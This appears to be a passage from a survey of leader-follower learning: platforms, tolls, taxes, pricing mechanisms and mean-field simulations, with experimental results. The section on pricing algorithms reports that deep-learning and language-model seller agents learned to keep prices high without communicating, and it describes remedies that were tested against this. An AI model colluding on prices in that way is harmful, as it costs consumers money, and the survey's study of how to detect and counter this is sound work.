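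In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where players remember only their opponent's last move, the answers to three questions fully describe the leader: what it does in the first round, after the follower cooperates, and after the follower defects. On a set of 12 repeated two-choice games, Gerstgrasser and Parkes reached near-optimal results in about 50,000 steps, including the follower's advance training. An earlier method reached similar results after 1.28 billion steps. With Q-learning followers that started afresh each time, training took at least 500,000 steps, and many runs were still far from the optimum after 2 million.

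The approach depends on finding a short list of questions that reveals what matters about the leader's policy. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave the case of several interacting followers to future work. Some followers can't supply a usable response. *CoNav-UAV* (2026) pairs a leader with a large follower model for drone navigation and reports that the follower's best response can be "neither differentiated nor queried". It therefore alternates between updating the leader and updating the follower, which in general finds only a Nash equilibrium.

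Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested advance training on a harder problem based on the Atari game *Space Invaders*. A seller and a buyer each play their own copy of the game, using its screen images as input. Neither starts with ammunition, and the seller receives five bullets at random times. For each bullet, the seller names a price and the buyer names the most it will pay, both between 0 and 1. The seller sells the bullet if the price is no higher than the buyer's limit. A hit earns the buyer a reward of 1 but the seller only 0.1, so both can gain from trade.

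The experiment compared leaders in each role, with 25 training runs per role. The leader committed to its prices or limits, and the other side responded with a policy trained in advance.

| Leader | Average price | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.656 | 3.281 | 1.019 |
| Buyer | 0.235 | 1.173 | 2.425 |

The leader got the better deal in both cases, but each leader maximised its own payoff, so the experiment shows the value of commitment to the leader rather than a gain in social welfare. Payments cancel out in the total payoff, which was 4.30 when the seller led and 3.60 when the buyer led. That difference may have little to do with leadership, because the buyer learned to play the game through different training in the two cases. The buyer might also have obtained a lower price from a better follower, because the follower trained as a seller refused to sell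 at 0.1, which is about the most a bullet is worth to the seller.

### Selling one item to two buyers

In the next experiment, the leader does aim to maximize social welfare. It tries to give one item to whichever of two buyers values it more, but it can't see their values. It offers each buyer a price in turn. The first to accept gets the item, and a buyer who refuses doesn't get a second offer. Welfare is the item's value to the buyer who gets it, or zero if neither does. Payments are transfers, so they don't affect welfare.

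In the main example, buyer 1's value is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 1. Buyer 2's value is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. A leader who knew both values would achieve an average welfare of

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.440.

Without that knowledge, the best plan is to offer the item to buyer 2 for 0.2 and then, if buyer 2 refuses, to buyer 1 for free. This plan loses welfare only when buyer 1 values the item at 1 and buyer 2 values it at 0.4, because buyer 2 takes it. That happens a tenth of the time and loses 0.6, so average welfare is 0.440 − 0.06 = 0.380. Starting with buyer 1 at a price between 0.2 and 1 is slightly worse, with average welfare of 0.360, because the item goes unsold whenever buyer 1 values it at 0.2 and buyer 2 values it at 0.

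Now each buyer first sends one of two messages, "low" or "high". The leader can use them as follows:

- If buyer 2 reports low, offer the item to buyer 1 for nothing.
- If buyer 2 reports high and buyer 1 reports low, offer it to buyer 2 for 0.2.
- If both report high, offer it to buyer 1 for 0.4.
- After any refusal, offer it to the other buyer for nothing.

If the buyers report truthfully, the item always goes to the one who values it most, and welfare reaches 0.440. Neither buyer gains by lying. With a value of 1, buyer 1 gets an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 by reporting high, but only 0.5 by reporting low. With a value of 0.2, buyer 1 gets 0.1 either way. The price of 0.4 keeps this buyer from exaggerating, since a false "high" would be worth 0.2 if the item were free. With a value of 0.4, buyer 2 gets 0.16 by reporting it truthfully and nothing by hiding it. With a value of 0,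 buyer 2 gets nothing either way.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues had the leader learn such rules by itself. In the response phase, the buyers choose messages by a no-regret method called multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of messages that would have given high payoffs. They continue until no buyer, whatever its value, could gain more than 0.05 on average by switching to a fixed message. The response is then an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. All 25 runs of the main example reached 0.440.

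In further tests, each buyer had three to six equally likely possible values, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, but still only two messages. The table shows the best welfare each run reached during training, averaged over 25 runs.

| Possible values per buyer | Full information | Best without messages | Learned with messages | Runs reaching full-information welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4400 | 0.3800 | 0.4400 | 100% |
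| 3 | 0.7222 | 0.6667 | 0.7222 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.7083 | 0.6667 | 0.7058 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.7000 | 0.6500 | 0.6896 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.6944 | 0.6500 | 0.6838 | 0% |

Every run beat the best mechanism without messages, but messages closed less of the welfare gap as the number of values grew. They closed all of it with two or three values, about 94 per cent with four, 79 per cent with five and 76 per cent with six. Some runs with five values closed the whole gap, so two messages can be enough there, and the other runs failed to find a good enough rule. With six values, it isn't clear whether the shortfall came from the learning or from the limit of two messages.

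These figures slightly overstate the method's performance because they use each run's best point in training. By the end of training, no run with five values was still at full-information welfare. The test of the buyers' responses also allows a tolerance of 0.05, which is about as large as the welfare gains of 0.03 to 0.06, so a stricter test would make the result more convincing.

The leaders in this experiment and the next use deterministic rules, which always give the same answer to the same query. This saves time because the computer can store and reuse each answer, but the leader loses any advantage from randomising. In the savings-tax game from the first section, a government that commits to the low tax gets 3. If it commits to tossing a fair coin between the two taxes, the citizen is just willing to save and the government gets 3.5 on average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*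 (2026) finds the same optimum in a game with the same payoffs for the leader.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Online sellers increasingly let algorithms set their prices, and in simulations these algorithms can learn to keep prices high without agreement or communication. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2023) simulated two sellers that learned by deep Q-learning. They settled at an average price of 1.65, between the single-round Nash equilibrium price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. Each had learned to match the direction of its rival's price changes, both cuts and increases, so undercutting brought a brief gain followed by a price war.

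A platform that assumed a one-round Nash equilibrium would miss this problem. It needs a model of the sellers' responses that includes what they learn from repeated play. It can then act as the leader by committing to a rule for which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give more exposure to sellers who cut prices. In their simulations, such rules could help both consumers and the platform, but the gains sometimes required the platform to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Banerjee proposed guaranteeing sellers who undercut some buyers for a limited time. This closed 47 per cent of the gap between the learned price and the Nash price, or 36 per cent when the sellers had different costs.

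In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) were the first to have the platform learn its own rule in two-phase episodes. The learned rules brought consumer surplus, which is what consumers gain from the products after paying for them, close to its maximum of about 0.94 and beat two rules that Johnson and colleagues had designed by hand. A platform that learned at the same time as the sellers, without separate phases, did no better than the stronger of those two. The two-phase method also worked when the platform had no access to the sellers' internal data during training.

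That success depended on knowing the sellers' costs. The simplest learned rule was a single price limit just above cost. When costs rose, it left consumers with no surplus, because no seller could profitably stay below the limit. A rule based on both sellers' prices worked better when costs rose, provided the platform's training had also included random prices.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues hid the sellers' costs from the platform, which sees only their prices. Both sellers have a cost of either 1.0 or 1.5, with equal probability, and choose from 15 prices between 1.0 and 2.1. For each pair of prices, the platform shows customers both sellers, only the cheaper one, or neither, except that a seller charging the lowest possible price always appears. Hiding a seller can push prices down, but it also reduces choice. At a price of 1.55, for example, showing both sellers gives a consumer surplus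 of 0.64, while showing one gives 0.49. In the response phase, the sellers run Q-learning under the platform's rule until neither has changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds.

The learned rules were compared with two simple rules. The first is a fixed cap that shows every seller whose price is at most 1.55. The second has the same cap but also gives sellers a reason to compete, by showing only the cheaper one unless both charge at most 1.31 or their prices are equal. The limits for both rules were chosen in a separate round of tests.

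| Rule | Surplus at cost 1.0 | Surplus at cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.6431 | 0.6431 | 0.6431 |
| Cap with competition | 0.8280 | 0.6431 | 0.7356 |
| Learned, mean of 25 runs | 0.8047 | 0.5897 | 0.6972 |
| Learned, median of 25 runs | 0.8429 | 0.6431 | 0.7430 |
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.5144 | 0.4129 | 0.4636 |

On average, the learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4 per cent but did worse than the simple rule with competition. Five of the 25 runs scored between 0.54 and 0.58, below the fixed cap, which pulled the mean down. The theorem doesn't rule out such failures. The six best runs scored 0.7550, so a platform that trained many rules in simulation and kept the best would do slightly better than the simple rule. It would also need far more computation, since each training run simulated the sellers' learning 20,000 times.

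If sellers always charged the lowest available price above their cost, the average consumer surplus would be about 0.87. Even the best learned rule falls about 0.12 short of this. The whole shortfall arises when costs are low and both sellers charge 1.31, although they could profitably charge 1.08. Like the platform's objective, this benchmark leaves out the sellers' profits.

One of the best learned rules shows where the small advantage over the simple rule came from. Under both rules, a low-cost seller does best to charge 1.31 if its rival does too. A higher price would remove it from view, and a price one step lower would reduce its profit from 0.152 to 0.133. Yet the sellers reached 1.31 in all 25 tests under the learned rule but in only 20 of 25 under the simple rule, where their prices stayed higher in the other five. The two rules differ only when the sellers charge different prices,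 which happens often while they are experimenting but not once both have settled on 1.31. The learned rule therefore guided their learning more reliably.

### Sellers that learn differently

A rule that works by guiding Q-learning sellers might not work on sellers that learn in another way, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave that test to future work. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that the learning algorithm can strongly affect prices. It studies markets without a platform rule, mostly ones where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Sellers using proximal policy optimisation or most other standard algorithms moved toward the Nash equilibrium price. But when two sellers both used UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has rarely tried, they stayed near the highest price allowed.

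Sellers run by language models kept prices high when they saw the full price history and chose a new price every round. Those that saw only summaries and updated their pricing every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price when they faced each other. A platform would therefore need to know how sellers use a model as well as which model they use.

The simple rule with competition may carry over to new sellers better than the learned one because, at each cost, it leaves only one pair of prices from which neither seller could increase its immediate profit, however the sellers experiment. Experiments with language models also suggest that changing the incentives works better than giving instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies on sellers run by the model DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above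 the Nash level. Charging sellers for the expected legal damages from high prices brought prices close to the Nash level, and adding a third seller that set random prices had the strongest effect.

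## What can a leader learn when it does not know what the followers want?

Suppose the city that tolls road B doesn't know how much drivers mind paying, just as the platform didn't know its sellers' costs. All drivers give the toll the same weight k, which is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. A toll of t feels like kt hours, so drivers use road B until x + kt = 1. The table shows the average journey time in hours for four tolls.

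| Toll | If the weight is 0.5 | If the weight is 1.5 | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.861 | 0.750 | 0.806 |
| 0.4 | 0.840 | 0.760 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.875 |

The best single toll is 0.4, which gives an expected time of 0.80 hours. A city that knew the weight would charge either 1 or 1/3, and the expected time would be 0.75 hours in both cases, so not knowing the weight adds 0.05 hours per driver.

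Whether the city can recover that depends on what it doesn't know. If the drivers' payoffs are unknown but never change, the city can learn them from one day's traffic. At a toll of 0.4, 80 per cent of drivers use B if the weight is 0.5, and 40 per cent do if it is 1.5. If the traffic counts are noisy, the city needs more days. If the weight changes at random every day, perhaps because commuters use the roads on some days and tourists on others, the city can learn from past traffic only how common each weight is. No fixed toll can then do better than 0.80 hours on average. Game theorists call such a weight a private type, and they call a game in which types follow a probability distribution a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

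A toll that changes with traffic can avoid most of the loss even when the weight changes daily. If the city charges 10 × (x − 0.5), the share of drivers on B settles at 0.58 for the lower weight and 0.53 for the higher one, and the expected time is 0.754 hours. The rest of this section is mostly about leaders who must choose their policy before they see the followers' response.

### Learning from the follower's choices

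In the savings-tax game, suppose the citizen loses 2 instead of 1 if she saves and the tax is high. The government commits to the low tax with probability p. Saving is worth p − 2(1 − p) to her and spending is worth 0, so she saves if p is at least 2/3. The government gets 4 − p if she saves and 2 − p if she spends, so it wants the lowest p at which she will save.

A government that doesn't know her payoffs can find this threshold by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. She spends at 0.5, saves at 0.75, spends at 0.625 and saves at 0.6875. Ten such trials, or queries, locate the threshold to within about a thousandth. This precision matters because the government gets 3.33 at the threshold but only about 1.33 just below it.

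Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, extended this search in 2009 to leaders with any number of actions. A commitment is then a point in a space with several dimensions, and flat boundaries divide the space into regions, one for each follower action. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Try random commitments until each sufficiently large region contains at least one of them.
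2. Start with the assumption that every follower action might be optimal anywhere.
3. Pick a commitment where two actions both still seem possible, and see which one the follower chooses.
4. Search by halving along a line from there to a known point in another region, which leads to a boundary.
5. Find enough nearby points on that boundary to work out its position, and rule out the actions on the wrong side.
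6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the regions no longer overlap, then calculate the best commitment in each region and choose the best of these.

With d leader actions, k follower actions and L bits of precision, the number of queries grows in proportion to (k log k)/ε + dk²L, where ε is the share of the space that the smallest relevant region occupies. If a follower action is optimal for only one commitment in a million, the leader may need about a million random tries to discover it.

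*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that works even when some regions are tiny. The number of queries it needs grows polynomially with the precision, but exponentially with either the number of leader actions or the number of follower actions. An earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. The paper also drops the assumption, made in previous work, that an indifferent follower chooses whichever action the algorithm needs.

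### When the payoffs are noisy

The halving search relies on a follower who knows its own best response. Bai and colleagues consider a learner that must infer the follower's best response from data. The learner tries pairs of actions, such as a tax rate and an amount of work, and sees noisy samples of both players' rewards.

A small error in these estimates can have a large effect. Suppose a leader can choose a safe rule, which always gives it 0.5, or a risky rule, which gives it 1 if the follower picks action X and 0 if the follower picks Y. The follower's own reward is a prize, which it wins with probability 0.501 under X and 0.5 under Y. It therefore picks X, and the leader gets 1 from the risky rule. If the first probability were 0.499, the follower would pick Y and the leader would get 0.

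The leader needs about 500,000 trials of each action to get the standard error of the difference down to 0.001, and even more if the difference is smaller. No number of samples guarantees a nearly optimal choice in every game. Bai and colleagues prove that for any number of samples, there is a game with two actions per player in which the leader loses at least 0.5 with probability at least 1/3, whatever algorithm it uses.

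They propose a more modest goal, which assumes that the follower picks whichever action is worst for the leader among those within ε of its own best payoff. gap_ε is the amount by which this assumption lowers the leader's best attainable value. In the example, gap_ε is 0.5 for ε = 0.01, because both follower actions are possible and the leader has to guard against the worse one. For ε = 0.0005 it is 0, because only X remains possible.

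Bai and colleagues' algorithm samples every pair of actions, treats each follower action that looks nearly optimal as possible, and chooses the leader action with the best worst case. With high probability, the leader loses at most gap_ε + ε. If the leader has A actions and the follower has B, the algorithm needs about AB/ε² samples, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving ε quadruples the number of samples. No algorithm can do substantially better.

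If the follower faces a decision problem with H steps and S states, as a worker does under an income tax, the algorithm needs about H⁵S²AB/ε² episodes for small ε. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of episodes by 32. If the rewards are linear in d known features, about d²/ε² samples are enough, regardless of the number of actions.

A leader that can adjust its rule finely may be able to give itself a margin of safety. In the savings-tax game, the government can set p at ε/3 above the threshold. Saving is then better for the citizen by ε, and the government loses only ε/3.

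### Leader regret and changing types

A leader that learns from live followers also pays for its mistakes while it is learning. Leader regret after T rounds is

T × V* − the sum of the leader's expected payoffs,

where V* is what the best fixed commitment earns per round once followers have responded to it. Unlike a driver's regret, this counts how the followers would have responded to a different policy.

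If the drivers' weight changes every day, a city that always charges 0.5 has a regret of 0.0125 hours per driver per day, because the best fixed toll is 0.4. If it switches to 0.4, its regret stops growing, but journeys still take 0.05 hours longer than they would if the city knew each day's weight, so a leader with no regret can still leave a welfare gap.

To find the best commitment, the leader must know how common each type is. Suppose ordinary citizens lose 1 by saving under the high tax and save if p is at least 0.5, while cautious citizens lose 2 and save only if p is at least 2/3. Setting p = 0.5 gives the government 3.5 from each ordinary citizen but only 1.5 from each cautious one. Setting p = 2/3 gives it 3.33 from each citizen of either type, which is better unless more than 11/12 of citizens are ordinary. If the government tries p = 0.6 for a while, only ordinary citizens save,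 so the share of savers shows how common they are. Letchford and colleagues show that two such extended trials per type are enough in general, if the leader knows each type's payoffs. Calculating the best commitment from this information is still NP-hard.

*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the leader knows each type's payoffs, and it allows many followers. If the leader sees the followers' types after each round, its regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, and this bound barely increases with the number of followers.

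If ten citizens each have two possible types and two actions, at most 21 of their 2²⁰ (more than a million) conceivable response patterns can occur, because p crosses at most 20 thresholds as it rises from 0 to 1. When the leader has only a few actions, the number of patterns that can occur stays manageable even with many followers.

If the leader sees only the followers' actions, regret still grows with √T, but the guarantee is much weaker. With ten followers, two leader actions, two types and two follower actions, the factor in front of √T rises from about 1.4 to 113, ignoring constants and logarithms. The true difference may be smaller, since Personnat and colleagues prove the same lower bound for both cases. They also assume that followers are myopic and don't affect each other, so their results don't cover traffic.

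The problem becomes much harder if the leader knows neither the types' payoffs nor their frequencies. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a leader, if it sees only actions, can have regret that grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs. For 32-bit payoffs, the lower bound is on the order of 2⁶⁴.

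An example shows why the halving search fails here. Suppose one type of follower cooperates only if p is above 0.7, another only if p is below 0.7001, and the two are equally common. Everyone cooperates between these values, and half the followers cooperate everywhere else. A leader that sees only that half are cooperating can't tell whether p is too high or too low. If it also sees which type cooperated, it knows which way to move. Bollini and colleagues prove that seeing the types brings regret back to about √T, although the bound still grows exponentially with the number of leader actions.

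### Learning in games with states and continuous choices

*No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (Lauffer, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2022) adds a state that changes over time. In its example, park rangers have a yearly budget for patrols, and poaching does more damage in the mating season. The leader knows how the state changes but not what the follower wants. It assumes that the follower's payoff is a weighted sum of p known features and has to learn the weights.

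Each response from the follower rules out some weights. Before each episode, the leader looks for the policy that would earn the most under any weights still possible, leaving a small margin of safety. If the follower responds unexpectedly, the leader can rule out a substantial part of the remaining possibilities, so it can be wrong only a limited number of times.

Regret grows in proportion to T^(1 − 1/p), which is √T with two features and T^0.9 with ten. Halving the average regret therefore takes 4 times as many episodes with two features and 1,024 times as many with ten. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, though the computation does. The states matter only to the leader, and the follower is myopic, so the model leaves out the kind of threat that kept the firm in place in the two-town game.

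*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* studies followers who choose quantities, such as how much electricity to use, and whose choices affect each other. Their costs are private, and the leader charges or pays each of them a constant rate per unit. Suppose a household's marginal cost of using x units is θx − 1, which is negative at first because the household wants some power. With a charge of p per unit, the household stops where θx − 1 + p = 0. If it uses 0.4 units at a charge of 0.2, the leader can infer that θ is 2. To bring its use down to 0.3, the leader should charge 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

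With noise and many households, the leader fits the unknown numbers by least squares. It alternates between charges that test the households' reactions and the best charges under its current estimates. The estimation error after t rounds shrinks like 1/√t, and the sum of the squared excess social costs grows like √t × log t. Ignoring the logarithm, a typical round's excess cost therefore falls like the fourth root of 1/t, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

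These guarantees assume that the followers' game has a single equilibrium and that their marginal costs are polynomial. The leader also knows the social cost function from the start. This function depends only on actions and payments, so it can't include the followers' private costs, which most economic models count as part of welfare. To include these costs, the leader would have to learn its own objective as well as the followers' behaviour.

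### Does learning pay if the follower looks ahead?

All of these methods assume that followers don't try to influence what the leader learns. Letchford and colleagues ensure this by assuming a new follower in every round. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the same follower plays every round, knows how the leader will react to its choices, and cares about the future as much as the leader does.

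In a classical result on pricing, a seller gains nothing by learning about such a follower, because no policy that adapts to the buyer's choices can beat the best fixed price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability, and the seller offers one item in each of two rounds. The best fixed price is 96, which earns an average of 32 per round. If the seller instead asks for 96 first and lowers the price to 35 after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 96 will refuse the first offer and gain 61 by buying in the second round. The seller's average then falls to 11.67 per round.

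Albert and colleagues show that a small change makes learning worthwhile. Suppose the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, or announce a lottery over these prices that the buyer must accept or refuse before the draw. The best fixed policy is a lottery with an average price of 35, which earns 23.33 per round. An adaptive seller asks for 61 first, keeps that price if the buyer accepts, and switches to the lottery after a refusal. A buyer who values the item at 96 gains 35 in each round by accepting, or 70 in total, but only 61 by waiting. The buyer therefore accepts, and the seller earns 26.17 per round. At a price of 96, the buyer had nothing to lose by waiting. (The seller would still do better if it could charge 96.)

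They also give a general condition under which the leader benefits from learning. Some group of types must respond to the best fixed policy differently from all the others, and the leader must prefer a different policy for that group. The leader then plays the fixed policy until the last round, and switches to the group's policy only if the follower has behaved like a member of the group in every earlier round. If the game is long enough, a follower outside the group loses more than it gains by pretending to belong to it.

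Albert and colleagues tested how often random games meet this condition. With five actions per player, 40 out of 100 games met it with two follower types and 71 with five. When the follower had 15 actions, the numbers rose to 73 and 98. Learning can also help in games that fail the condition, so these figures understate how often it helps, and they don't measure how much. The policy in the proof changes only the last round, so its average gain per round shrinks as the game gets longer. Random payoffs may also lack the direct conflict over money that exists in both pricing and taxation, and that makes learning useless in pricing.

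Finding the best adaptive policy is NP-hard. Even writing it down can be impractical, because it must specify a response to every possible history, and a follower with two actions can produce over a billion histories in 30 rounds. Albert and colleagues suggest learning only in the first few rounds and then fixing the policy, which worked well in their tests. In a version of the game of chicken, where two players want the same resource, the best adaptive policy raised the leader's average payoff per round from 0.17 to 0.50 over two rounds and 0.61 over five. Some of this gain may come from the leader's ability to promise rewards and threaten penalties rather than from learning, because the experiments don't separate the two.

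### Followers who mislead the leader

A follower who looks ahead can take advantage of a leader that learns naively. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who consistently behave like a different type. In the savings-tax game, an ordinary citizen can pretend to be cautious. During the halving search, she spends at 0.625 although saving would earn her 0.25. If the government stops after four trials and commits to 0.6875, she gains 0.375 in every later round, whereas an honest citizen would gain nothing. The government gets 3.31 per round instead of 3.5.

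Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, reduce the temptation by making the leader react more slowly. Suppose the leader can't use what it sees until D rounds later, perhaps because a third party withholds the data. If the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and its discount is γ, misleading the leader can gain it at most

γᴰ/(1 − γ).

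It will therefore never give up more than this amount in a single round. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds lowers the limit to about 0.1, and a delay of 66 rounds lowers it to about 0.01. With γ = 0.99, lowering it to 0.1 takes a delay of almost 700 rounds.

The leader still has to allow for small lies. A citizen willing to give up 0.1 might misreport her preference when p is between 0.45 and 0.55, but not outside that range. A government that commits to slightly more than 0.55 gets about 3.45, close to the 3.5 it could get with full knowledge.

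Delay can add little regret in the long run. When a seller learns about demand, Haghtalab and colleagues bound its regret by about √T + 1/(1 − γ), so the follower's patience adds a fixed term that matters less over time. In general finite games, patience multiplies the bound instead. The approach also needs a follower who discounts the future more heavily than the leader. As γ approaches 1, the required delay grows without limit, which is consistent with the pricing theorem for equally patient players. If the environment is changing, a leader that waits hundreds of rounds may act on outdated information.

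Manipulation is less of a concern when there are many small followers. One driver among thousands barely affects the traffic count, so she has little reason to take a slower road today in the hope of a lower toll next year. A haulage company with a large fleet might have reason to do so, because its route choices affect the count more.

### Followers who respond to the past

A follower can also be hard to learn from even when it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Many learning algorithms respond to the average of all the leader's past actions. If a government has charged the low tax for 100 rounds, a follower using one of these algorithms behaves as if p were 1. To find out how it would behave at p = 0.5, the government has to charge the high tax for the next 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds of the low tax, it would have to charge the high tax for another 1,000.

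*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) adapts the query method to followers that respond only approximately optimally because they rely on forecasts of the leader's actions. Followers that forget faster are easier to test, but if the follower never forgets, even approximating the best commitment can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with its number of actions.

In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025), the leader changes its average behaviour in small steps. It moves in whichever direction improves its payoff, and when it can't improve further within one region, it checks the neighbouring ones. The search ends at an approximate local Stackelberg equilibrium, where no small change would help the leader much.

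The number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the game if no region is too thin and the boundaries between regions are well separated. But it grows exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable.

In security games, where a defender allocates guards to targets, a local equilibrium is as good for the leader as the global one, but in other games it can be much worse. If the government in the savings-tax game starts at p = 0.1, the citizen spends, and small reductions in p raise the government's payoff. The search ends at p = 0 with a payoff of 2, although an ordinary citizen would save at p = 0.5, giving the government a payoff of 3.5.

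## How can one leader plan for thousands of followers?

About 13,000 taxis work in Manhattan. Suppose a ride-hailing platform wants its drivers to spread out, so it charges a fee in districts that already have too many of them. Each fee schedule creates a new game among the drivers, because the best district for one depends on where the others go. The platform has to predict the outcome of that game before it can judge the schedule.

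In *Transition-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Stackelberg Mean-Field Games*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) use this example and point out that the work of tracking each driver separately grows exponentially with the number of drivers. With 10 districts, 10 drivers can arrange themselves in 10 billion ways, and each extra driver multiplies that number by 10. Even a single fixed rule can be too hard to evaluate, because doing so requires finding an equilibrium among the followers. In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) note that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, so nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

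If the drivers are interchangeable, the platform only needs to know how many are in each district. For 10 drivers, that reduces the 10 billion arrangements to 92,378, but for 1,000 drivers there are still about 3 × 10²¹. A mean-field approximation uses the share of drivers in each district instead of the count. Nine shares are enough to describe 10 districts, because the tenth is whatever remains, and this is true whether there are 1,000 drivers or a million.

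### A game against a distribution

A Stackelberg mean-field game has one leader and an infinitely large crowd of followers. Its solution has three parts:

- A representative follower best-responds to the leader's rule and to the distribution of all followers.
- If everyone behaves like the representative follower, the result is that same distribution.
- The leader chooses the rule that gives it the highest payoff once the followers have settled in this way.

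On the two roads, suppose the toll on B is 0.5 and a driver expects half the traffic to use B. Time and toll then add up to an hour on either road, so choosing B half the time is a best response. If everyone does the same, half the traffic uses B, as she expected. The leader chooses the rule φ that maximises its long-run payoff J(φ, μ*(φ)), where μ*(φ) is the distribution that φ leads to.

The followers still act selfishly, so this distribution is usually not the best one for them. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, contrasts this outcome with mean-field control, in which all players cooperate to minimise a common cost. The leader's rule is meant to close the welfare gap between the two.

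A rule may also lead to several equilibria, so the leader can't be sure which one will result. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that followers dislike crowds and placing a condition on how their rewards combine. The assumption about crowds suits taxi drivers who compete for passengers, but not people choosing a messaging app, who want the one everyone else uses.

### Taxing 1,000 households

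Stackelberg mean-field reinforcement learning applies this model to macroeconomic policy. It was tested in TaxAI, a simulated economy based on real data, in which a government sets taxes and households decide how much to work and consume. The government's goal in these tests is economic growth, measured by GDP.

The government has one neural network that chooses taxes and another that estimates their long-run value. The households share a similar pair, but these networks take each household's own circumstances as input, so rich and poor households can respond differently. At each step, the government announces its tax and the households respond. Training then updates the households' networks several times, using samples of the population's recent behaviour instead of every household's individual choices, before it updates the government's networks.

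Earlier simulated economies of this kind had about 100 households, and this one had up to 1,000. Training took about 4 hours with 100 households and 14 hours with 1,000. (Outside economics, Li and colleagues had already reached 100,000 identical followers in their fleet-management and food-gathering tests.)

With 100 households, GDP per person was about 20 times as high under the learned policy as under the 2022 US federal income tax, and 4 times as high as under the Saez formula. Welfare, measured as the sum of the households' utilities, differed much less. Each utility is at most 1, so the highest possible score is 100. The learned policy scored 96.9 and the federal tax 94.2. A version of Zheng and colleagues' tax planner scored 97.2 with less than half the GDP. The Saez formula scored only 73.8, but incomes were more equal under it, with a Gini index of 0.21 compared with 0.52 under the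 learned policy.

Under the federal tax, the simulated economy lasted 290 years with 100 households but collapsed after one year with 1,000. With 1,000 households, GDP per person was almost 80 million times higher under the learned policy than under the federal tax. These differences probably reflect the simulation, or how its households learn, more than the merits of the taxes.

The designers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. One version had no mean-field approximation, so the networks had to work with the households' individual behaviour. In another, the government learned independently, without taking the followers' response into account. The table gives welfare as a percentage of the maximum. "Pre-trained" households had first learned to imitate data from a 2022 survey of American families.

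| Version | 100 households | 1,000 households | 100, pre-trained | 1,000, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| No mean-field approximation | 48 | 50 | 94 | 95 |
| No leader–follower update | 82 | 83 | 98 | 44 |
| Neither | 83 | 87 | 98 | 51 |

Both parts seem to help when the households start without pre-training. With 100 pre-trained households, removing the leader–follower update raises welfare slightly, but with 1,000 it lowers welfare greatly. The welfare measure is questionable, because it evidently doesn't count the years lost when an economy collapses. The version with neither part scored 83 per cent even though its economy collapsed after a year.

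### What a low exploitability score means

To check whether the players had reached an equilibrium, the designers calculated exploitability, the sum of what the government and a household could each gain by changing only their own policy. The full method scored 0.002 with 100 households and 0.023 with 1,000, while the other versions scored between 0.65 and 3.16.

A score of zero indicates a Nash equilibrium, because the government's part of the calculation holds the households' behaviour fixed. If the toll on the two roads costs anything to run, a leader who charges nothing gets a perfect score of zero, while one who charges the Stackelberg toll does not.

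Li and colleagues use a better test. They freeze the leader's policy, let the followers reach a new equilibrium, and only then record the leader's payoff. Under this test, the Stackelberg toll easily beats no toll.

The government's learning rule has a similar weakness. It samples households' responses to the current tax but, as written, holds them fixed when calculating the effect of a slightly different tax. Its estimate of long-run value can still capture later effects, such as lower savings next year.

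The designers also tested the learned tax on a mix of households, some using the policy learned in training and others imitating the survey data. GDP per person rose with the share of households that used the learned policy, so part of the gain came from how the households behaved. The designers suggest that the government should encourage households to adopt that policy, but a tax alone can't make them adopt it.

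### Updating everyone at once

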